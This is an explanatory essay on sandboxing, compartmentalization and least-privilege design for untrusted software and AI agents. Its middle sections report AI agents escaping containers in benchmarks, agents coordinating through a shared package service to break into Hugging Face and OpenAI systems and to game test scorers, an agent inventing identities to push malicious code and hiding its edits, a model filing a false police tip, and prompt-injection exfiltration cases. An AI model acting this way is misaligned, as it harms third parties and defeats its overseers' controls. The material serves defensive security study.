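Processes and most uses of CHERI rely on the operating system's kernel, and the Linux kernel is one enormous program full of third-party code, so a faulty network card driver has the authority of the whole kernel. A microkernel such as seL4 does only a few jobs, mainly dividing up memory and processor time and passing messages. Drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs, each with its own capabilities, which in seL4 are entries in tables that only the kernel can change.

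Later proofs build on the machine-checked proof that seL4 matches its specification. They show that a program can't change anything its capabilities don't cover and, in suitable configurations, can't read it either. These proofs assume that the hardware works correctly and that the engineers have set up the capabilities as they intended. They leave out covert timing channels.

Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, examined critical security flaws in Linux and judged that a system built on a verified microkernel would have eliminated 40% of them completely and made almost all the others less than critical. They advocate microkernels, and they based this estimate on analysis rather than a practical trial. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial in which Boeing engineers rebuilt the mission computer of an unmanned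 helicopter on seL4, a verified microkernel. Professional attackers who controlled one virtual machine on it could not take over the rest. The main drawback is that existing software doesn't run on seL4 directly. Engineers have to adapt it or put a complete Linux system in one of the compartments, where a flaw in one part can still compromise everything else in that compartment.

### The converter in pieces

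The document company can't split a closed-source program, but it can divide the job around it. One small program, the receiver, accepts uploads from the internet and saves them without interpreting them. The converter runs in its own microVM, reads one upload and writes one PDF. A third program, the filer, moves the PDF to the archive. Only the filer has the archive's password, and it never interprets a document either.

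A bad library inside the converter now has access to only one customer's document and has no network connection. It can still spoil the PDF of that document. The company's own two programs are short enough for a person to read, and the company can write both in a language that prevents memory errors.

The vendor could go further and give each library its own compartment. The library that decodes scanned pages, for example, takes a compressed image and returns a width, a height and the pixel colours. A page scanned at 300 dots per inch has about 2,480 × 3,508 pixels and takes up 26 MB at three bytes each. Copying that much between compartments takes a few thousandths of a second, which is a negligible delay. A library that the converter calls for every letter would be a worse candidate, because the delay of crossing the boundary would recur thousands of times per page.

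### Checking what comes back

Before the split, the converter's programmers had no reason to distrust the image library's answers. Now those answers are the library's only means of attack. Suppose it returns a width and a height of 65,536 each. The image would need

65,536 × 65,536 × 3 = 12,884,901,888 bytes

but a program that calculates with 32-bit numbers keeps only the remainder after dividing by 2^32, which is exactly 0. The converter would set aside no memory for the image and then write the pixels over its other data. To prevent this, it has to reject unreasonable dimensions before multiplying and confirm that the number of bytes it receives matches. If the two compartments share memory, the converter must also copy the values before it checks them, as Sandlock does with requests.

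The filer should also choose the PDF's file name itself, because a hijacked converter could otherwise name a file in another customer's folder. Chrome similarly doesn't rely on a renderer to identify the site it is showing. A hijacked renderer may claim to be showing the bank's site and ask for the bank's cookies, the small files that keep users logged in. The browser process ignores the claim and looks up which site it assigned to that renderer. Getting this right everywhere is difficult. In PortSwigger's *Confining untrustworthy code*, Oskov lists several browser features, including payments and live connections, in which Google had to fix ways to bypass Site Isolation.

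*Iago Attacks* (Checkoway and Shacham, 2013) examined systems that protect a program's memory from a hostile operating system. The program still relies on the kernel for services, and it was written to trust the kernel's replies. The paper showed that a hostile kernel could make the protected program run whatever the attacker wanted just by choosing the numbers it returned.

In *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software*, Lefeuvre and colleagues (2023) measured how common such weaknesses are. They chose 36 places in 25 popular applications where an engineer might draw a boundary, and sent altered data across each one. They found 629 vulnerabilities. Most had been harmless as long as both sides trusted each other, but one was a real flaw that had been in sudo, a standard administration tool, for about ten years. The size of an interface did not predict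 how many weaknesses it had, so counting functions is a poor way to choose where to divide a program. Some weaknesses could not be removed with a simple check and required redesigning the interface.

Even perfect checks on the library's output cover only its form. If an image library changes the amount on an invoice from 1,000 to 7,000 euros, the result is still a valid image and passes the checks. The company could look for such changes by comparing the pixels with those from another maker's decoder, much as the Boeing 777 compares its processors' results.

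### An agent's tools as dependencies

The AI agent that replaces the converter has its own dependencies, which might include a plug-in that repairs damaged files, another that sends email, and a remote service that finds missing fonts. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, any outside resource may contain hostile code, and it may also return hostile text that the agent obeys. Pinning, signatures and source review address only the hostile code.

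Compartments contain a plug-in's code about as well as they contain other libraries. The company can run the repair plug-in in its own microVM, without the mail password. The plug-in's text is harder to contain because it has to reach the model to be useful. The converter can reject an impossible width, but there is no equivalent test for a sentence, so a tool that returns web pages is much harder to check than one that returns only a page count. The text can also be harmful when the tool's maker is honest. Anthropic gives the example of an approved GitHub connector that loads a poisoned description file written by a stranger.

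ChainDrop combined the two kinds of dependency. Likhith found that the worm planted settings files for AI coding tools in the projects it infected, so that starting a session with Anthropic's Claude Code could run it again without an npm installation. Anthropic had earlier fixed a related weakness, in which Claude Code ran commands from a downloaded project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the project.

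Tools can also change after the company has approved them. In September 2025 the firm Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email, had started secretly copying every message to its developer. Fifteen earlier versions had been harmless. Pinning one of those versions would have protected a company, because a local tool is a file that the company keeps.

A remote tool runs on its provider's machines, where the provider can replace it at any time, so the company cannot pin a version. The company can store a copy of the tool's description and ask a person to approve any change to it, but the provider can change the program without changing the description. Anthropic recommends trying unreviewed remote tools on fake data first, in an environment where they can do little harm. A provider that recognises the fake data can pass this test by making the tool behave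 well only while it is being tested, as Volkswagen's cars did when they detected an emissions test.

Anthropic also prefers to inspect a tool's answers before the agent reads them, even though this adds a delay. If a poisoned answer causes the agent to send a contract to a stranger, the log will show only a successful, authorised request.

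## Do sandboxes hold when the program inside is a capable AI agent?

An outsider who hijacks the document converter has to supply the knowledge needed to escape its sandbox. An AI agent already has much of that knowledge. It can check which kernel it is running on, recall published flaws in that kernel, write a program to exploit one, and try something else if the program fails. Its operator also gives it a shell to work with, whereas someone attacking the converter gets one only after breaking in.

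### Containers with planted weaknesses

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes SandboxEscapeBench, a test of whether agents can break out of containers. The researchers are from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models.

In each of the test's 18 tasks, an agent gets a shell inside a container and has to read a file outside it. The researchers planted a weakness in every task. Eight are in the container software or its settings, six in the kernel, and four in Kubernetes, which manages large numbers of containers. The easiest to exploit are careless settings, such as Docker's privileged mode. The agent is told to escape but not which weakness is present. The container runs in a virtual machine with no known flaws, so an agent that gets out of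 the container is still confined.

Each model had five attempts at each task and could process up to 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in about half of their runs. They did well on the two easiest levels, which an experienced professional would solve in under half an hour, and succeeded in 40% of runs on the third. No model solved any task on the two hardest levels. Many attempts cost about a dollar, so an attacker could afford a lot of them.

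The researchers had to update the paper within two months of publishing it. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, escaped at least once on every task. It had a budget of 100 million tokens, 40 times the original limit, and success rates in the first round had risen steadily with the budget. The larger budget doesn't fully explain the result, though, because with the same 100 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 failed 31 runs and GPT-5.5 failed 32, while Mythos Preview failed only 14.

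In all 14 of those failures, the model had crashed the sandbox while trying to exploit a flaw. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because it ends the agent's run and attracts attention. The document company might not, because if several conversions share a virtual machine, an agent that crashes it stops all of them. This is another reason to give each upload its own virtual machine.

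The planted weaknesses show what a capable agent does with a badly configured or unpatched container, which is common in practice, but not how often it would escape from a well-maintained one. All 18 weaknesses are publicly documented, so a model may have read about them in training. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that every successful breakout in the first round used an already disclosed flaw. The test also had no monitoring. Because the prompt asked for an escape, the results don't show whether an agent would try one unasked.

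The scores can also understate what a model can do, because it may refuse to attack a sandbox it could escape. GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27% of its runs, but it stopped before using up its budget in 92% of its failures, and it wrote something that looked like a refusal in almost half of all its runs.

While building the test, the researchers found that models had escaped in four ways nobody had planned, two of them through default login details left in the virtual machine. These accidental results are among the most telling, because the researchers were specialists designing a sandbox specifically to withstand escape attempts.

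Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (August 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber broke out of an ordinary virtual machine three times, the last time with the help of previously unknown flaws, but did not escape from Firecracker.

### From a package service to Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had no instruction to escape. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a setup that many security engineers would have considered sensible. Each training or test run had its own container. The agent inside could use a shell and install software packages, and a separate set of controls governed its network access. Some runs were meant to have no internet access.

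Programs need packages, though, and packages come from public registries on the internet. OpenAI therefore ran its own copy of Artifactory, a commercial program that fetches packages from outside and stores them for internal use. The containers all contacted this shared service instead of the internet, and many used the same login.

The trouble began with tasks that agents could not complete. On 8 May, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive files it could not open. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them. That failed, but the agent discovered that it could save a file there. Four days later, another agent was missing a data file and left a note in Artifactory asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found such notes and began to answer them. The login OpenAI had given the agents allowed this, so they had not broken into anything.

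By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that let them reach the internet through Artifactory. A month later, some had made themselves administrators of it. Their activity overloaded the service, which went down on 4 July. OpenAI had seen parts of this earlier without recognising what they meant. After the outage, it rebuilt Artifactory, took the shared login away from new runs and blocked the flaws it had found. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

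An agent was on the internet again within about a day. Other agents found a new place to leave messages, which any agent could use if it had the minimal rights needed to install packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this second message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

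Most of the agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. The set includes 198 tasks that no model has solved, some of which are probably impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to find solutions online. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. In both explanations, the agents were trying to pass a test. METR also found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task.

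Between 10 and 13 July, the agents got steadily further into Hugging Face's systems by exploiting flaws in them and using login details that customers had accidentally published. They ran their own code on 41 workers of the company's live dataset service, gained administrator access to a cluster of machines, read some private data and copied four private code repositories. They went from one worker to several clusters in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Along the way, agents used a stranger's account at another storage provider and broke into an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running.

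Agents also compromised OpenAI's own network. On 19 July, they used a recently published Linux kernel flaw to take over the machine running their container, then gained administrator access to a research cluster. SandboxEscapeBench's kernel tasks include flaws of this kind. An alert about this activity led OpenAI to investigate, and *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how the company then learned that it was behind the other intrusion. It asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details, which Hugging Face had already cancelled because of the attack.

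### What was switched off

OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the tests without several protections that its customers' agents have. No classifiers (separate programs) blocked dangerous hacking requests, no second model reviewed risky actions, and the instructions left out the usual warnings to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its standard product set-up, including those warnings, could cut the models' tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

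That is a large effect, and it suggests that the incident is weak evidence of how often a commercial agent would do the same. It is less reassuring for testers, who often have to remove the protections to get a useful measurement, leaving only the sandbox. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Joshua Saxe, an outside expert, says that removing the protections is normal practice in such tests and that what has changed is how capable the models are.

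The model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied the software and received a reward. In a later review, OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common as a training run went on. A leak in a training sandbox therefore affects later versions of the model too, because each reward for using it makes them more likely to look for other leaks.

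The number of agents mattered as well. Suppose each run has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. Over 10,000 independent runs, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995%

OpenAI's experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, which could share their discoveries on a message board. METR found that some agents put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to gather information for the group. A sandbox that would contain any single agent may therefore fail against all of them working together.

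### Which principles the isolation broke

On 9 July an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, and the agent then went through Artifactory instead. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as a failure of complete mediation. The controls checked connections that the agents made themselves, but Artifactory could make connections for them, and nothing checked whether the agent behind the request was entitled to the result.

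The paper finds a breach of information flow in the message board. OpenAI wanted the runs isolated from each other, yet they could all write to one service, Artifactory, and read what others had written there. Lampson would have called this a storage channel. His rule would have barred the agents from calling Artifactory, because it was neither trusted nor confined. It had broad outside access, and METR's understanding is that nobody designed it to keep its users apart.

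Least privilege failed because the agents needed to download certain packages but could do much more. A second service had the same problem. It was meant to give some runs controlled access to read web pages, but it also let them write to the web. In May, agents used login details they had found online to create a Hugging Face repository through this service. OpenAI has no evidence that this episode was connected to the July attack.

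The document company could easily repeat the mistake on a smaller scale. Its agent sometimes needs a missing font, and rather than give it internet access, the company might set up an internal server that downloads and keeps any font the agent requests. A hijacked agent could then request a font from an attacker's address and put a line of the customer's contract in the font's name. If other agents can see which fonts the server holds, they can read that line too. It would be safer to choose a few hundred fonts in advance and put a read-only copy in every microVM. The agent would occasionally lack a font, but there would be no font server for it to send requests to.

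Researchers disagree about whether repairs like this can keep pace with better models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the incident doesn't show containment is hopeless, because these defences didn't follow the principles. It concedes that the principles are hard to follow when the barrier depends on large, general-purpose services. Artifactory, for example, became part of the trusted computing base but was far too large to check.

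OpenAI removed Artifactory from the environment. It now requires virtual machines for high-risk code and puts two independent layers of network control around them, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. It is also trying to ensure that a compromised program can't change its own network rules. Agents came close to doing this in July, when they created new entry points from the internet into OpenAI's cloud systems.

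### Three ways to isolate the same model

Anthropic runs its Claude models in three products and isolates each one differently. In the chat service claude.ai, the model runs code on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code, a tool for programmers, works directly on the user's computer. Claude Cowork does office work for people who may never have used a shell. Its first version ran entirely inside a virtual machine on the user's computer.

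| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main barrier | A gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | The operating system's own sandbox functions | A virtual machine with its own kernel |
| Files within reach | Temporary files, deleted after the session | Can read the user's files but change only the project folder | Only folders the user has shared |
| Main drawback | Can't work on the user's own files | The user has to judge requests for exceptions | Slow to start, and the company's security software can't see inside |

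Claude Code originally had no sandbox and asked the user for permission before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and paid less attention as they saw more of them. Anthropic then added a sandbox that blocks the network by default and lets the agent work freely inside the project folder, and the number of requests fell by 84%. Cowork's users can't be expected to judge shell commands, so Anthropic gave that product a fixed boundary that doesn't depend on user approval.

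If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable, because the program that runs the agent was inside it. Anthropic moved that program outside and left only code execution in the virtual machine, so Claude can still respond and help fix the fault. It also moved out plug-ins installed on the user's computer, partly because some of them need to reach other local programs. Those plug-ins now have the same access as any other software the user installs.

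An internal exercise in February 2026 showed why the sandbox boundary matters even when the model behaves as intended. A researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt for Claude Code that looked like routine work, and the employee ran it. One step asked Claude to send a cloud account's login details to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 repetitions. Because the request came from the user, there was little sign of an attack. A rule that blocks unknown addresses would have stopped the transfer without detecting any deception.

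Cowork's sandbox restricted network access by address, but it let Claude contact Anthropic's own servers because the product can't work without them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could get Claude to upload a user's documents to those servers under the attacker's account. Wang and Zheng warned of this weakness in rules that check only the address. Anthropic fixed it by adding a program inside the virtual machine that passes on a request only if it carries the login issued for that session.

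Anthropic concluded from these failures that the weakest part of a sandbox is often the part its owner built. The virtual machine software, seccomp and gVisor had been dependable, but Anthropic's own network filter had not. This makes sense because attackers have probed the established tools for years and developers have fixed the flaws those attackers found. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* supports this conclusion. Automated monitors reviewed recent tests of unreleased models and, among those run with Anthropic's sandbox tools, found no case in which a model broke through the sandbox to reach outside systems. They did find several configuration mistakes that models had used.

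The record covers one company's products, and Trail of Bits' result with an ordinary virtual machine shows that an established tool isn't always enough. The rule also needs a small qualification, because software's age helps only if attackers have been testing it in its current role. Artifactory was an established commercial product, but its makers had built it to deliver packages, and OpenAI was also relying on it to contain agents.

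### Tests with an open connection

Some of the year's most serious incidents involved no escape, because the agent already had internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes one from July 2026. The institute was testing seven models in 122 runs on simulated company networks. It had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' protections against hacking.

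In 10 of the runs, agents did things to real people and organisations that nobody had asked for. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. They occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five, and in one of Sol's 35. The actions were not independent, since most belonged to one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

That agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of lasting harm. No agent attacked AISI's own systems or tried to leave the sandbox, and everything happened through a connection the sandbox was meant to allow.

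The cause was partly the same as at OpenAI. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. In others, the agent had everything it needed and went out of bounds anyway. One agent left public notes on GitHub offering to cooperate with others on the same task, and later agents found and used what it had left there. Isolating the virtual machines from each other does not separate agents that are all online, because they can still leave messages for each other on the internet.

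AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Anthropic faced the same question after similar incidents of its own. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but that a configuration mistake had left the tests online. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public registry, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

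A model that believes its target is imaginary might behave better if it knew the truth. Anthropic tested this by editing one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Mythos 5 still attacked, although it acknowledged a greater chance of doing real harm. On the other hand, each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single agent that stuck to its exercise and did not hide what it was doing, and in some cases the model tried to stop. These agents had also been told to hack something, while the document company's agent never receives such an instruction.

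Newer models have not obviously improved in this respect. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did.

An agent can cause trouble on the internet without hacking anything. In October 2026, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions that Claude models had taken on real websites. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one from 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out small tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model filled it in, claiming that it might have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated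 it.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes more of the report. Other Claude models exploited flaws on outside servers and got around restrictions to reach data that its owners charged for. Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal tests until it is satisfied that its monitoring catches such behaviour. AISI still gives agents internet access, but now requires a specific reason first.

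Haiku's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but, as Anthropic put it, they "did not rule out form submissions". Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults was meant to prevent this kind of gap. The prohibitions were also only text in a prompt, which a model may misread or ignore. A network filter that let the agent load pages but not submit forms would have stopped the tip, but it would also have prevented many of the tasks Anthropic wanted the model to try.

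## How little authority can a program or an agent be given and still do its work?

The agent that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list used its legitimate access to the booking service, without escaping any sandbox. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition on AI security, points out that the agent's permission covered which service it could call but not whose booking it could change, and the service didn't check that either. A sandbox limits what a program can reach, but someone must also limit what it may do there.

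### Access lists and capabilities

An operating system can store each column of Anderson's table of subjects and objects with its object, as an access-control list of who may use the object and how. Or it can give each subject its own row, as a set of capabilities. A capability is a reference that a program can't forge and that identifies one object and permits certain uses of it. CHERI's pointers and the entries in seL4's tables are capabilities.

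Access lists make it easy to see who can read the accounts file and to remove someone. Capabilities make it easy to see everything one program can do, but a right is harder to take back once the program has passed it on. For an opaque component, how it asks for access matters more. With access lists, the converter asks for a file by name, and the operating system checks whether the converter's account has a right to that file. The converter can try any name, and all the account's rights apply to every request, which engineers call ambient authority. In a pure capability system, the converter can use only what someone has handed to it.

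*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how ambient authority caused an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler recorded usage statistics in a file called STAT, so the company had given it permission to write in the system folder that held STAT. The billing records, BILL, were in the same folder. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them typed the name of BILL. Because the compiler had permission to write in that folder, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

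The compiler had authority from the company to write the statistics and from the customer to write the debugging output, but it could not indicate which authority it was using. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy. Refusing all names in the system folder could have blocked customers with a good reason to write there, and refusing only BILL would have left other sensitive files in the folder unprotected. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, then found programs that needed more than two. With capabilities, the company gives the compiler a capability for STAT, and the customer passes it one for the output file. A customer with no right to BILL cannot pass a capability for it.

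The document converter can make the same mistake even if its vendor is honest and its code has no bugs. Suppose it accepts a format that inserts pictures by file name. If a customer's document names another customer's scanned contract, the converter opens the scan with the company's authority and includes it in the PDF. The access check passes because the converter's account may read that file. If the company instead gives the converter one file descriptor for the upload and one for the PDF, with no power to open anything by name, the scan will be missing from the PDF.

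AI agents are easier to confuse because they can take instructions from any text they read. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* that a message from one agent can also make a cooperating agent misuse its rights. Capabilities solve only part of this problem. A hostile line in an invoice can't give an agent a capability it lacks, but it can influence which of the agent's capabilities the model chooses to use.

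### How a program can give up authority

Ordinary programs expect ambient authority, so moving them to a pure capability system would mean rewriting them. Watson, Anderson and colleagues (2010), in *Capsicum*, extended the operating system FreeBSD so that a program can start normally and then give up its authority:

1. The program starts with all its user's rights and opens the files and connections it will need.
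2. It narrows each descriptor, choosing from about 60 separate rights. For example, it can keep the right to write to a file and drop the right to read it. It can't add the dropped right again later.
3. It makes a system call named cap_enter. From then on, the kernel refuses requests that name anything in the system at large, such as a file path, another process or a network address.
4. The restriction also applies to every program it starts, and none of them can lift it.

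The team tried this on tcpdump, a tool that displays network traffic and has a long history of security flaws. The basic change took two lines. They then found that tcpdump could still read whatever the user typed, so they restricted that descriptor as well. tcpdump could also no longer look up the names of other machines, because a library didn't try to open a settings file until after cap_enter, when it first needed the file. An engineer who removes authority has to find all such delayed requests.

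The compression program gzip is closer to the document converter. Watson and colleagues kept the part that opens files outside the sandbox and moved the risky compression code inside, where it receives only an input and an output descriptor. This took 409 lines of code and added 2.4 milliseconds to each run. At first the divided program ran faster than the original because they had not passed the chosen compression level into the sandbox, so gzip was using the wrong algorithm.

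Only the vendor can make such changes inside the converter. The document company has to restrict it from outside, with a launcher that opens the two files and blocks access to everything else.

### What Android's permissions showed

Even developers find it hard to list exactly what their own program needs. Android 2.2 had 134 permissions, and each app's developer had to declare which ones the app required. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) describes a tool that compares the permissions an app requests with the functions it calls. About a third of the 940 apps tested requested permissions they didn't use.

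Most of these developers seem to have tried to request only the permissions their apps needed. More than half of the over-privileged apps had only one unnecessary permission, and 6% had more than four. The documentation was a large part of the problem. It listed the required permissions for 78 functions, but the researchers' tests found 1,259 that needed one.

Users were supposed to catch excessive requests. At the time, Android showed the full list of permissions before installation, and the user could accept all of them or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 users and watched another 25 install apps. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed, and 42% of the laboratory participants didn't know that permissions existed. Still,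 one in five laboratory participants could describe a time when they had cancelled an installation because of permissions.

Android now asks for sensitive permissions when an app first needs them. This gives users more context, but they still have to judge each request.

### Why an agent's task doesn't come with a policy

Felt's tool could examine a finished app, but an agent has no fixed program to examine because it decides what to do as it goes. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The agent needs permission only to open that page and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, but by now it has read text that strangers may have written. Erasing its memory before working out a new policy would be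 safe, but the agent would lose useful context.

Sometimes nobody can write the policy until the agent has started work. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) discusses a task in which the agent has to invite the person named in a colleague's message to the channels listed there. The right policy permits only inviting that person to those channels. The name and channels may be unknown until the agent reads the message, and at that point outside text helps determine the policy. Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum the user's task needs, but acknowledge that this minimum is often unknown in advance.

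The more a request leaves open, the harder it is to limit the agent's authority. "Send an email to Jane telling her I'll be 15 minutes late" specifies everything the agent should do. *Trident* (2026) concludes that when a request specifies almost nothing, as in "Do what Jane's email says", no policy can always tell the user's wishes from an attacker's. Many useful requests are somewhere in between.

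### A policy for each task

The Trident system is designed for these in-between requests. In the paper's main example, a user's manager, Jane, has forwarded an email from a caterer. The user tells the agent to do what the caterer asks, pay from the team account and let Jane know. The system handles the request in five steps:

1. **The outer limit.** Before anyone uses the agent, an administrator writes a root policy that holds for every task. In the example, it lets the agent email colleagues and known vendors, and pay at most $5,000 to one of three vendors on file. The administrator also writes templates, which are rules with a blank to fill in later.
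2. **The draft.** When the task arrives, a model reads the user's request, the root policy and the descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a ceiling for this task, with one payment and a few permitted recipients, and a narrower starting policy that doesn't allow any payment yet. It also selects templates, such as one that permits a single payment to an account from a vendor's record.
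3. **The check.** An ordinary program, not a model, checks that the policies fit inside each other.
4. **Filling the blank.** The agent looks up the caterer in the company's vendor records. The monitor copies the account number from the record into the template, and the agent may now pay that account once.
5. **The decision.** The monitor checks every action. It refuses anything outside the root policy without asking the user. If an action is inside the root policy but outside the policy for the task, it normally asks, and an approval covers that exact action once.

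The check in step 3 has to confirm that

actions in the starting policy ⊆ actions in the ceiling ⊆ actions in the root policy

where ⊆ means "is contained in". It also tests sequences of actions, because several payments can each be under the limit and exceed it together, and it tests each template with every value that could fill the blank. If the draft fails, the program returns an example of what went wrong, and the model tries again. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent such a check, because the policy language is too simple to express arbitrary programs.

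Suppose an attacker adds a line to the email saying the caterer's bank details have changed. The payment then fails because the account number must come from the vendor's record. The attacker could still inflate the bill, since no trusted record contains the right amount, but the $5,000 limit applies and the money goes to the real caterer.

The paper tests the system with four models on 45 tasks, 43 of which let outside text determine part of the plan. It also tests *Progent* (2025), in which a model writes the policy and then revises it after reading the results of the agent's actions. The table gives the range across the models.

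| | No defence | Progent | Trident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed under attack | 20–68% | 34–69% | 54–74% |
| Attacks that succeed if the user approves every request | 13–68% | 7–42% | 3–5% |
| Attacks that succeed if the user rejects every request that shows the attack | Not applicable | 6–12% | 0% |
| Approval requests per attacked run | None | 1.2–3.3 | 0.9–1.3 |

These results are good for security, but the agent still fails many tasks. When the choice of actions depended on outside text, Trident completed only 22–41% of attacked runs. Nearly all of 48 sampled failures were mistakes by the models, and only one happened because the system had withheld text the agent needed. A run cost between 10 and 24 cents, several times as much as an unprotected one. The researchers avoided the latest models, whose training makes them resist this kind of attack, so the unprotected figures are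 probably worse than a company would see with a current model.

### Why a model's policy needs checking

After each action, Progent asks a model whether the policy needs changing and, if so, asks for a new version. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that an attacker has to get past both prompts, but that both depend on the model ignoring hostile instructions in the outside text it reads. An attacker who gets past both can make the model grant the permission the attack needs.

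Trident's policy model never reads such text, so an injection can't reach it. The model can still misinterpret the request or write a rule that is too broad, so the checker is necessary. *ActGov* (2026) likewise limits a model to proposing rules, then uses a logic solver to check them for gaps and conflicts.

*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes a checker that approves or rejects an agent's action based on where each part of it came from. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report the result in a named GitHub repository. The PDFs may influence the text of the report, but only the user may supply the repository's name. If hidden text in a PDF names another repository, the checker rejects the action. The checker made no unsafe approvals in 3,746 recorded events. When the researchers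 made it treat all sources alike, it accepted 94% of the events it should have rejected. They have not yet tested it against attackers who adapt to it.

A checker can confirm that a policy stays within an outer limit, but not that it captures what the user meant. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this an open research problem. The outer limit can also be wrong. One of Trident's rare failures on an older set of tests came from an injection that told the agent to visit a web page, which the root policy allowed for any task.

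*Architecting Secure AI Agents* argues that fixed rules can't judge whether a change of plan serves the user's purpose, so an AI model has to make at least some of the security decisions. Security then can't be completely guaranteed. Trident instead keeps models out of these decisions and sends unclear cases to a person.

### What a person's approval is worth

Claude Code's users approve 93% of requests. Such a high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are legitimate, but a long run of harmless requests makes the rare bad one hard to notice.

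Trident's results allow a rough estimate of how rare hostile requests are. The user saw the attacker's action in only 6.7% of attacked runs, mostly because the agent never proposed it. If one upload in 1,000 contains an attack, then about one in 15,000 leads to a hostile request. With roughly one request per upload, an employee would have to stay alert through about 15,000 harmless requests to catch a hostile one.

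Anthropic reports that experienced users of Claude Code auto-approve its actions about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt it more often. The company now offers a mode in which a classifier handles approvals. The classifier blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands but misses about 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task, so Anthropic treats it as one layer inside a sandbox.

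An approval can also apply to the wrong thing. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) traces many attacks on coding agents to checks that approve a name, such as a file name, that later refers to something else. Commey built a system that identifies the file, program or address a request will affect and checks that object. Each approval covers one use of one identified object. Of 74 attacks, 66 succeeded against a simple list of allowed tools, 56 when the agent's commands also ran in a sandbox, and 2 against Commey's system. The system completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations but only 4 of 7 longer tasks.

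In Anthropic's exercise with the deceived employee, asking the user would have helped little, because the user had given the instruction to send away login details. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given those instructions would have done the same.

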